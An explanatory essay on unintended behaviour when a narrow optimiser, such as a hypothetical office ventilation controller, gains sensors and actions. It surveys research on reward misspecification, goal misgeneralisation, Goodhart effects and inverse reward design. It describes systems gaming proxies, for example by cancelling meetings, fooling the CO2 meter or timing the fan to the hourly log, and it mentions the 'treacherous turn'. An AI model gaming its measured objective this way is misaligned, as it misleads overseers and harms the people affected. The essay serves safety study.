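# Unintended behaviour when a narrow optimiser gains new sensors and control over other systems

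## A narrow controller and what changes when it is widened

A controller is a system that repeatedly reads measurements and chooses actions to keep or bring about some condition. A thermostat is a controller, and so is the software that runs a data centre's cooling. Some controllers are also optimisers, which search possible actions for the one that scores best on an objective, a measured quantity the designers want as low or as high as possible. Engineers usually build such a system for one task, with a few measurements and a few things to adjust.

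Owners often extend a narrow controller later by connecting another data feed or letting it operate nearby equipment. Widening means adding sensors, actions or connected systems while the objective stays the same. A widened controller can behave in ways that nobody specified, even when every component works as its makers intended. An office ventilation system illustrates this.

### The control loop

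People breathe out carbon dioxide, so its concentration in a closed room rises with the number of people, and fresh air lowers it. *A benchmark for data-based office modeling* (2015) describes an 80 square metre laboratory at the KTH university in Stockholm, where more than 20 students may attend a lecture. Between 8:00 and 18:00, the ventilation system uses the carbon dioxide concentration to set the flow of fresh air, from 0.08 to 0.28 cubic metres a second.

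Now take a hypothetical office floor. One fan supplies all the rooms, and the ducts divide its air among them in fixed proportions. A carbon dioxide meter hangs in the largest meeting room, because the designers expect that room to be the most crowded. The controller has to use as little fan energy as possible while the meter reads below 1,000 parts per million (ppm). Its loop has four parts:

- The sensor is the meter. (More generally, a sensor is any source of information that the controller's choices can depend on, including a data feed.)
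- The policy is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action.
- The action is a fan speed. Everything the controller is able to do, directly or through other systems, makes up its action set.
- The objective is fan energy, subject to the limit on the reading.

Every few minutes the controller takes a reading and the policy sets a fan speed, which changes the air and therefore the next reading. The policy π maps the observation oₜ (the reading at time t) to the action aₜ = π(oₜ) (the fan speed). The best policy keeps the reading under the limit with the lowest expected total fan energy.

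The designers want air that people can work in, but the objective contains only the carbon dioxide reading from one wall sensor. It is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for what the designers want and leaves part of it out. Even the 1,000 ppm figure is weakly sourced. Many practitioners attribute it to Standard 62.1 of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers. *Please Don't Blame Standard 62.1 for 1000 ppm CO2* (Persily, 2021) points out that the standard had contained no such limit for almost 30 years. According to ASHRAE's *Technical FAQ*, indoor carbon dioxide does not give an overall indication of air quality. Filters, for instance, remove infectious aerosols but not carbon dioxide. ASHRAE also warns that a reading depends on where the sensor is placed.

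When the controller can adjust only a fan, the gap between proxy and purpose seldom matters here. Speeding up the fan lowers the reading and also freshens every other room, and the controller has no way to do one without the other.

### Adding inputs: a clock and badge data

The building manager first connects a clock and the count of people who have badged in at the door. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) explains that managers without such data have to schedule ventilation without knowing how many people are in the building, and that home working has made the number harder to guess. *Using Statistical Models to Detect Occupancy in Buildings* (2022) cites earlier research in which occupancy data cut the energy used for heating, ventilation and air conditioning by up to 80 per cent.

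The fan has the same speeds as before, but the controller can now change speed without waiting for the meter. It can air the floor before a nine o'clock meeting and slow the fan as people leave. The best available policy cannot score lower on the objective than before, because the controller can still use a policy that ignores the new inputs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test, in which a variable has "value of information" if connecting it to the decision would raise the best score that any policy can reach.

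A new input may contain information that its label doesn't describe. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. If race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the grades, then every optimal predictor responds to race, even though race is not an input. Similarly, the badge feed contains a head count but also records which teams come in on which days. It misses anyone who enters through the garage.

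### Adding control: dampers and room bookings

Next the manager lets the controller reassign meetings in the room-booking system and set the dampers, the movable plates in the ducts that determine how much air each room gets. The objective is the same, but the controller can now send most of the fresh air to the room with the meter. It can also move a large meeting from that room to one without a meter, and then slow the fan.

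| | Narrow controller | With clock and badge data | With dampers and bookings too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | Least fan energy, reading below 1,000 ppm | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Choices can depend on | The reading | The reading, the time, the head count | Also the bookings |
| Action set | Fan speeds | Fan speeds | Fan speeds, damper positions, room assignments |
| Reading and air quality can come apart through the controller's actions | Hardly | Hardly | Yes |

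Everitt and colleagues have a second test that fits this step. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and look for a path that runs from the decision through some variable to the objective. There can be an "instrumental control incentive", meaning that influencing the variable is a way to score better, only if such a path exists. The number of people in the metered room always affected the reading, and through the limit on the reading it affected fan energy. The controller's decisions had only a faint effect on the number of people, since people leave a stuffy room, until the booking system gave it another way to change that number. The diagram does not show how strong the incentive is. Moving a meeting might save a great deal of energy or almost none.

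The manager has just handed over new affordances, which are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world in a given setting. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues use the term in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in 2023 by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, to separate several senses of "capable". Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now; a language model that could operate a web browser cannot browse without an internet connection. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current situation. New tools enlarge contextual and reachable capabilities but leave absolute capabilities unchanged, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before anyone changes a system's affordances. If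 the office booking system also switches the heating in booked rooms, the controller can affect the heating through the booking system, though nobody connected the controller to the heating.

### Powers, regularities and beliefs

Three things about such a system can change separately: what it can cause, which regularities its choices depend on, and what its designers believe about both. People easily confuse them when discussing the system.

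The range of things the ventilation controller can do changed when someone connected the dampers. That range depends on wiring and permissions, and an engineer can list most of it.

The regularities are harder to list. A policy may depend on few badges meaning few people, or on the room being full on Mondays at ten, and it works as long as those regularities hold. The same good behaviour may depend on several different regularities, and the policy need not state any of them. The grade predictor in the earlier example depends on race through the school, though no line in it refers to race.

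The designers reasonably believed that a reading below 1,000 ppm in the largest meeting room meant acceptable air on the whole floor, and their tests would have supported this. The belief was true because meetings took place where staff had booked them and the ducts distributed air in fixed proportions. The new connections remove both conditions, and no one could tell this from the old test results.

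### Fixed rules, search and learning

The effect of widening a controller depends on how it chooses its actions. A fixed rule is the simplest case. *Operator learning for energy-efficient building ventilation control with computational fluid dynamics simulation* (2025) includes a baseline rule for a classroom that sets airflow in proportion to the number of occupants divided by the maximum, always at the same downward angle. Giving that rule control of the dampers would change nothing, because it contains no instructions for them. Fixed rules can still cause surprises when conditions change or when several rules interact, but a person wrote each response explicitly, so other people can inspect it.

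The same study compares that rule with a controller that searches. A model predicts the carbon dioxide concentration each setting would produce, and an optimiser picks the setting with the best combined score. The researchers set a target of 400 ppm and score weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.12 to put air quality first and balance control stability with energy use, but did not specify the resulting actions. If dampers are added to the action set and the model, the search will consider every damper position, including those no engineer would have thought to try.

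A learning controller derives its policy, or its model of the building, from data. (The classroom system both learns a model and searches over it.) In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. The data come from particular circumstances, so the controller may also behave unexpectedly when circumstances differ. A difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Widening the controller can itself cause one. Suppose it learned from two years of records in which staff chose their own rooms. Once it starts to move meetings, those records no longer describe the building it is running.

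Search and learning make unspecified behaviour more likely because, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. An optimiser may therefore disrupt them heavily for a tiny gain on the task. The paper adds that a system with direct control can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct, whereas one that only makes recommendations has less scope for harm. A controller that suggests room changes to a receptionist is safer than one that makes the changes itself.

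*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning and search systems that surprised their builders. Some of the surprises were welcome, such as the strategies that game-playing programs discovered, while others were exploits, and the same search process produced both. Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises occur.

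Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, come closer to a controlled test of widening. They trained agents in simulations on a proxy and then scored them on the objective that the proxy stood for. In a traffic simulation, finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy score roughly unchanged and lowered the true score. In a simulated epidemic, the agent set the level of social distancing, and the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. More testing in the population gave the agent better information, which again led to a similar proxy score and a slightly lower true score. However, the traffic agent gained finer control of an existing actuator rather than a new one, and the effect of better information in the epidemic was small. Across all the simulations, the true score dropped for five of the nine proxies they tried.

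### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

Unintended behaviour may just be a malfunction. If the meter drifts and the fan keeps speeding up and slowing down all day, the controller is failing at everything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from a system that stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The best-known demonstration by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A figure starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained a neural network on many varied levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it ran to the right-hand end and generally passed the coin by. In their slides,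 they distinguish this from a plain failure of capability, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

On the training levels, going to the coin, going right and going to the end wall all earned the same score, so the reward could not favour any one of them. To find out whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on through it. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, but neither had learned to track the coin.

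Here, a "goal" means a pattern of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing the probability of a run if it comes from something that optimises some reward with its probability if it comes from a mechanism with no objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the policy scores low and the first probability is higher. They could calculate both probabilities in a tiny grid world. A policy that went efficiently to the wrong square had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while the probability for a policy that got stuck was 0.07. They concede that the calculation is infeasible for large systems.

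The fault can lie in the objective or in what the system learned, and the difference matters because a better-written objective would not fix the second kind. If the ventilation controller sends all its air to the metered room, it scores perfectly, so the objective is at fault. If it has instead learned that the room is full on Mondays at ten, and airs an empty floor every Monday of the summer holidays, it wastes energy and scores badly on its own objective.

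More varied training might help. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication, in which scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This remedy requires someone to notice which two things always occurred together in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that selects training levels by how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. In small grid worlds, this method worked better than random variation, though not in every case.

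Later work has gone beyond the single failure in CoinRun, an old experiment with a small network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that they had not encountered together. Preference scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the agents' more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the others. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted after a second round with a different target. If that holds outside toy mazes, a controller that is widened and then retrained will keep some of its earlier preferences.

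The same questions apply to any widened system, whether it runs a fan or an aircraft: what someone added, what the designers assumed the system could do and had learned, what it then did, and how they found out. In CoinRun, the last question is easy to answer because the researchers moved the coin themselves and watched. The office manager has an energy bill and a meter reading, and both would look excellent while the air in the other rooms was stale. The manager would have to hear about it from the people in those rooms or use a second meter.

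## Why a wider choice of actions can turn a good result into a bad one

Letting the ventilation controller operate new dampers and a booking system, like giving it new inputs, cannot lower the best score it can reach. But the policy that now scores best may be far worse for the people in the meeting room than the old one was.

*Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes the general argument under the label "more options, more problems". A system picks whichever option scores best on its objective. When it has few options, the top-scoring one may also be good for people. If it gains more, another option may score higher, and the earlier good result is no evidence that the new one will be good too.

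The article's example comes from an early journal proposal to teach AI systems their goal by showing them pictures of smiling faces. A weak system with that goal can make people smile only by doing its work well. Once it controls a few simple robots, it can tickle them. Once it understands people better, it can give them heroin. Its objective never changes. Arbital presents this as an oversimplified fable, but the logic needs nothing exotic, and a few symbols make it precise:

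- V is the true value of an outcome to people, on a scale where 0 is the outcome if nobody runs the system. (The article assumes that human wishes are consistent enough to fit on one scale.)
- U is the system's objective.
- Π₁ is the narrow set of policies that the system can find and carry out at time t, and Π₂ is the wider set at a later time u.
- Pₜ and Pᵤ are the system's probabilities at those times. Qₜ is the programmers' probabilities at time t.
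- E[V | π; Pₜ] is the expected V of policy π, calculated with the probabilities Pₜ.

Write π₁ for the policy in Π₁ with the highest E[U | π; Pₜ], and π₂ for the policy in Π₂ with the highest E[U | π; Pᵤ]. The problem occurs when three inequalities hold together:

- E[V | π₁; Qₜ] > 0
- E[V | π₁; Pₜ] > 0
- E[V | π₂; Pᵤ] < 0

At time t, both the programmers and the system's model predict an outcome that people would like. At time u, the system's model correctly predicts an outcome that people would dislike, but the system goes ahead anyway because it ranks policies by U.

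If the middle inequality is reversed, the system already predicts a bad outcome at time t and behaves well only until nobody can stop it. Arbital calls this a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term. It requires a system that can model its programmers, which a ventilation controller cannot do and does not need to.

### The ventilation controller in numbers

Suppose the controller runs the meeting room for a day, and the room's fan has three speeds. The outcome scores 20 if people use the room in good air, 0 if the room is empty and −10 if people use it in bad air. V is this score minus the energy used in kilowatt-hours. Without the controller, the room would stay locked with the fan off, so V would be 0.

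To put the controller's objective on the same scale as V, let U be 20 for a reading under the 1,000 ppm limit and −10 for a reading over it, again minus the energy. This scoring doesn't change which of the options here the controller chooses.

| Option | Energy | Meter reading | U | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low fan | 2 kWh | 1,300 ppm | −12 | −12 |
| Medium fan | 5 kWh | 950 ppm | 15 | 15 |
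| High fan | 9 kWh | 700 ppm | 11 | 11 |
| *Added:* cancel the bookings, low fan | 2 kWh | 500 ppm | 18 | −2 |
| *Added:* blow fresh air at the meter | 3 kWh | 900 ppm (1,500 in the room) | 17 | −13 |

When the controller can only set the fan, it chooses medium, and V is 15. After its choice of actions widens, it cancels the bookings, which raises U to 18 and lowers V to −2.

The manager finds the empty room and forbids the controller to cancel bookings. The controller then chooses the action with the next best score, blowing fresh air at the meter, and V falls to −13. The patch has made things worse because people now sit in bad air instead of not meeting at all. Arbital argues that this is to be expected in general, because a patch blocks one expression of a tendency without changing the tendency, so the system moves to the nearest strategy that nobody has blocked. A second ban would restore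 the medium fan, and with only five options anyone could write both bans in advance. That gets harder when the action set contains every damper position combined with every possible change to a week's diary.

U and V are exactly equal on the three original options. Even careful engineers who tested the fan alone for a year would therefore find nothing wrong with the objective. On the two new options, U and V differ by 20 and 30, and these options score highest on U. Arbital calls this pattern Goodhart's Curse, in which choosing the highest U also tends to choose the places where U overstates V the most. It happens here because airing a room full of people takes energy, and a policy that gets a good meter reading without giving them fresh air saves that energy.

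A good result with a narrow choice of actions does not guarantee a good result with a wider one, but widening the choice is not always harmful. If the manager had added only a window motor, the controller might have run the low fan with the windows open, at 2 kWh and 900 ppm throughout the room, which would have raised V to 18.

The philosopher John Danaher described an objection that many people would raise, that engineers can test a system in a constrained environment before they release it. Arbital compares this to drawing at random from one barrel, which supports statistical claims about that barrel but not about a different one. This is a minor problem for an office, since the manager can test again after connecting the booking system and will notice an empty diary on the first morning. It is more serious where the first bad day does lasting damage, or where the testers' instruments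 don't show the fault, as with the air blown at the meter.

### More information, same actions

Π₁ and Π₂ are sets of policies, so a new sensor widens the controller's choice even when the fan has the same three speeds. With a clock, for example, the controller can respond differently to the same reading at 9:50 and at 10:10. The clock and the badge feed are therefore not necessarily harmless, even though, unlike the booking system, they add no actions.

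*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) sets out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. In the paper, an "experiment" is any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. Each action brings a certain loss in each state, so a decision rule has a list of expected losses, one for each state. Experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, for any set of available actions, every list of expected losses attainable with β is also attainable with α. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when, for every set of actions and every weighting of the states, the lowest expected loss with α is no higher than with β.

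Blackwell also showed that α is more informative than β if someone could imitate the outcome of β by adding random noise to the outcome of α, without knowing the state. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and then removes that restriction.

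An added sensor is the easiest case. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that observing X and Y together is more informative than observing X alone.

However, the result concerns what a decision maker can attain. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it for Bayesian decision makers, who update their probabilities correctly on what they see. A controller that learned from a few months of badge data may misinterpret the data, and then its score can fall even on U. The result also covers only the objective the decision maker uses to choose. The controller chooses by U, so the result guarantees nothing about V.

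Suppose the building system logs the carbon dioxide reading once an hour, and only logged readings count towards the limit. A controller that receives only the current reading can't time its fan use to the log, so it runs the medium fan all day, with U and V both at 15. Now the manager connects a clock. The controller can run the low fan for 45 minutes of each hour and the high fan for the last 15, which we assume brings the reading under 1,000 ppm just in time. This uses three quarters of 2 kWh plus a quarter of 9 kWh, or 3.75 kWh, so U rises to 16.25. But people sit in stale air for much of every hour, so V drops to −13.75, even though the clock is accurate and the controller uses it correctly.

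Reviewers are less likely to foresee this harm than the one in the booking example. An engineer reviewing new permissions would probably ask what a controller might do to people's diaries, but few would ask what it might do with the time of day.

### Objectives that leave something out

These examples show that a bad outcome is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it is certain. In their model, V depends on L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. The other assumptions are these:

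- Resources are limited. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are feasible, and C rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The objective U depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The system improves U step by step through feasible states and in the end pushes it as high as it can go.

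Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so only those two enter the objective. If the lowest possible value is zero, the best feasible state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20, while the system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends with about 7.07 for each of those and zero for the other two, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, V rose, levelled off and then fell, and this eventually happened for every pair of attributes they put into the objective.

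Their first theorem explains the zeros. If the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum there. Otherwise the system could score higher by giving up a little of an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

That end state may still be acceptable. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. For any level of V, however low, full optimisation of U takes V to that level or below if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described, provided that, for each level, the feasible states with V at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, compactness here means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

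The proof starts with the set of all feasible states in which V is at least the named level. This set is compact, so some state in it has the highest U. From that state, the system can raise U further by lowering an omitted attribute and raising one that U includes. The system therefore has to leave the set to maximise U, and outside the set V is below the named level.

Dropping any one of the assumptions weakens the conclusion in a different way. For example, if people value two attributes equally and both use equal resources, with V = s₁ + s₂ and a limit of 10 on the sum, the set is no longer compact, because s₁ can grow without limit while s₂ shrinks to match. A system that maximises s₁ alone can then keep V at 10 forever. In general, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without compactness there is at least one incomplete objective that a system can optimise fully while V keeps returning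 to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns normally rule this out, because the set is compact under mild conditions if each further unit of an attribute adds less value than the last for the resources it takes.

The damage is limited when the omitted attributes cannot fall far. An empty meeting room is worth 0 and can't become emptier, so cancelling the bookings does the manager limited harm. A system that stops early may also stop while V is still rising.

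The theorem also assumes that the system can move to any feasible state, so it can trade any attribute for any other. This is the assumption that a wider choice of actions changes. A controller with a single fan can't make these trades, because each fan speed fixes the energy, the reading and the air in the room together. Every damper and permission that the manager adds lets the controller change one of these without the others, which brings it closer to the system in the theorem.

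An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little reward. The agent can also stop at an instrumental goal on the way, which is useful only as a step. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except that it adds M/20 at the instrumental goal. If the agent can reach the terminal goal only once in 1,000 steps, that goal gives an average reward of M/1,000 a step, while waiting at the instrumental goal gives M/20. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never receives M, so a small error in the objective can cause a large harm. A low carbon dioxide reading is likewise a means to a usable room, and an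 objective that rewards the reading itself also rewards keeping the room empty.

### Holding things constant, and stepping in

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to make the system leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the objective measures the other attributes correctly, any gain in U is then an equal gain in V. In the office, the controller would have to leave the bookings and the air in the room as they were while it looked for savings. This requires someone to know that meetings matter and to measure the air where people sit, but not to decide how much a cancelled meeting is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the set of things to protect is presumably large and unknown. Researchers have instead tried to penalise changes to the world as a whole, but the pair expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

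The other remedy is for a person to inspect the state at regular intervals, then replace the objective, keep it or switch the system off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because in the worst case the system makes a tiny gain on an attribute in the objective while causing an enormous loss on an omitted one, and it may do so in its first moments. The only policy that guards against this is to switch the system off at once.

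So they also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the ones in the objective. The person can then use each attribute's "sensitivity", the value gained from it per unit of the constraint it uses up. If the objective contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small enough step that raises U also raises V. As the sensitivities change, the person writes a new objective for the next step. This continues to bring gains until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

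Combining the two remedies works better still. At each step, the objective contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all other attributes constant. This moves resources from where people value them least to where they value them most, and the process converges on the best feasible state. The proof requires a concave V and a convex constraint, which roughly means that returns diminish and trade-offs get steeper.

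These guarantees hold only if the system changes the world no faster than the person can react and does not interfere with the person's ability to change the objective. The person must also see the whole state, including things that no meter records. A controller fails the speed condition badly if it can clear a week's diary in a second and its manager reads the energy bill once a month. Limiting it to one room change a day, with a weekly review, would come closer to meeting the condition.

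### Treating the objective as evidence

The remedies discussed so far let the system take its objective literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe that a designer writes an objective with particular situations in mind. The objective probably leads to good behaviour in those situations, or the designer would have written a different one, but it may be meaningless in others. The system should therefore treat the objective as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account where the designer expected to use it.

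They express this as a probability. Let w̃ be the stated weights, which give a reward for each feature of the world, such as grass or dirt. Let w* be the weights that the designer really has in mind, and M̃ the training setting. A route ξ through the world has feature counts φ(ξ). Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

where the expectation is over the routes that a robot with weights w̃ would take in the training setting. In words, a designer is more likely to write down w̃ if it leads to routes that are good by the true weights. The number β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives the probability of each possible w* once the robot has received w̃.

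If the training setting contained no lava, no route there touched it, so the weight on lava does not affect the result of the formula. The calculation therefore gives the robot no new information about lava. A literal reading would take the missing penalty to mean that lava is harmless.

If the robot maximises expected reward, it behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain, so being uncertain about the weights does not make it careful. To make it careful, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample.

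The same calculation works for the office. The designers wrote U when the controller had only a fan. U and V give the same score at each of the three fan speeds, so they are equally good guesses at what the designers wanted. Cancelling the bookings scores 18 by U and −2 by V, so its worst case is −2. Blowing air at the meter has a worst case of −13. The medium fan speed scores 15 by both, so a cautious controller keeps using it even if no one has banned the other two actions.

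Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared the cautious robot with one that maximised its reward as written.

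In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate feature, but the designer had given lava no meaningful weight. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that relies on one sensor may head straight for the lava. The cautious robot treats a reward based on either sensor as equally likely, so it goes to a target that both sensors identify. It reliably avoided the lava in these versions.

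Two harder versions gave the agent 50 raw measurements for each cell and no lava feature. When the researchers fitted the reward directly to these measurements, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the results were much the same as in the simple versions. When they first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on the label, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of those three labels, and on some maps it labelled at least one lava cell a target. Any controller that receives categories such as "occupied" or "empty" instead of measurements could have the same problem, because the processing can remove the sign that something is new.

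Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the method, which is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. In the office, opening the windows would raise V to 18, but a designer who worries about rain and burglars would have written the same objective when the windows had no motor. The cautious controller has to allow for that possibility, so it keeps the windows shut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask follow-up questions, and the manager could say in a minute whether the windows may be opened.

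The method also has technical limits. Rewards in the experiment were simple weighted sums, and the method fails if the true reward is not close to any of the candidates the robot considers. It assumes that designers make independent random errors, but real designers may all forget the same thing. During inference, the robot must repeatedly solve a planning problem, which is slow in a complex environment. The method requires a record of the setting for which the objective was written, and few owners of an extended building system are likely to have one.

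### Limiting the search

If the objective is unreliable far from familiar conditions, another option is to optimise it less strongly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems. It builds on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about how the gap between the proxy's score and the true goal changes as selection for high scores becomes stronger.

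The effect of more optimisation depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the gap between the proxy and the goal. If they are more common in the goal, the highest-scoring outcomes are mostly good and more optimisation keeps helping. As extreme gaps become relatively more common, the highest-scoring outcomes are increasingly ones that the proxy overrates, and further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. In some cases, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

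Maier and colleagues point out that no one can express the true goal of a general-purpose system mathematically, so no one can calculate how the gap behaves or where the turning point lies. They therefore propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. They also call the harmful case a plausible default, because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained.

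The premise about the turning point is sound, but the rest is less secure. The underlying theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, and the claim about the default is a judgement about real systems that nobody has measured. Any safety margin is also a guess, because nobody can locate the turning point. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell has the same gap, since V may rise for a long time before it falls and the theorem does not establish when the fall begins.

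For a narrow controller, at least, an owner can set a limit that people can check. The manager could restrict the controller to combinations of fan speed, damper position and room booking that staff have used before. That rules out the cancelled meetings and the air blown at the meter, and it also rules out the open windows until someone tries them by hand.

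## Evolved circuits that made their own sensors

The manager can restrict the ventilation controller to familiar combinations only if somebody can list everything the controller observes and does. For a physical device, that list may be incomplete. From the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used a computer to search for electronic circuits that did simple jobs. Some of the best-scoring circuits depended on radio waves, a laboratory instrument or a soldering iron, though nobody had intended any of these as an input.

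Researchers call the method hardware evolution. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, describes the basic cycle:

1. The computer generates a set of random strings of ones and zeros. Each string describes a circuit, for example by listing which switches are closed.
2. It tests every circuit and gives it a score.
3. It keeps or recombines the strings with high scores, flips a few digits at random and drops most of the rest.
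4. It repeats the testing and breeding until some circuit does the job.

Some researchers test evolved circuits in simulation, but the Sussex group built each one on real hardware and measured it. The search program is the optimiser, the score is its objective, and the circuit is its output.

### A search for an oscillator

Paul Layzell's evolvable motherboard has about 1,500 electronic switches, which can join plug-in components in any combination. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell plugged in ten transistors and searched for an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a regular rate. The target rate was 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz).

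Engineers usually set an oscillator's rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to make on a chip, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any. But a random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve. He therefore also rewarded the output's amplitude (the size of its voltage swing), even when the output was just noise.

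A converter between the board and the computer turned the output's frequency into a voltage, provided that the signal was stronger than 10 millivolts. The computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the equipment to settle and took 20 samples at intervals of a tenth of a millisecond. Write a for the average amplitude, f for the average frequency, f₁ and f₂ for the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, and T for the target. For frequencies above 60 Hz,

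score = a + k · (f₁ / f₂) · (T − |T − f|),

and at or below 60 Hz the score was a alone.

The constant k converts frequency to volts on the converter's scale, where 25 kHz corresponds to 3 volts. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target and shrinks as f moves away from it. The fraction f₁ / f₂ is 1 for a steady frequency and smaller for an unsteady one. A steady 25 kHz therefore adds 3 to the score, and a steady 20 kHz adds 2.4. An output that wanders between 20 and 25 kHz, averaging 22.5 kHz, adds about 2.2.

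Layzell set the 60 Hz limit because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz, and he wanted to be sure that the converter was detecting oscillation and not mains hum. So he had considered signals from outside the circuit and excluded the one he expected.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, with a frequency within 1 per cent of the target and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

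### Circuits that worked as radio receivers

Some other circuits also scored highly. When the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, they saw signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were not oscillating. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

To pick up such signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input with very high impedance, so that the input draws almost no current. The metal tracks printed on the motherboard, connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, provided both. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gave a plainer account of the experiment in the art and science journal *Leonardo*, but the editors' last changes made it say that the researchers had arranged the aerial. The circuits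 had acquired the aerial through the search, so the journal later printed a correction.

The circuits passed partly because the scoring formula checked for steadiness over only a short time. The fraction f₁ / f₂ used twenty samples a tenth of a millisecond apart, which cover 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz. The radio signals were steady for that long, but someone watching an oscilloscope sees a much longer stretch. The reward for amplitude also helped, because it favoured amplifiers from the start, and a circuit that amplifies stray signals above 10 millivolts gives the converter a frequency to measure.

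A longer sample would have excluded these circuits, but a circuit that received a steady outside signal near 25 kHz would still have scored as well as an oscillator, because the formula doesn't depend on where the oscillation comes from. Longer tests also slow the search, which may have to score many thousands of circuits.

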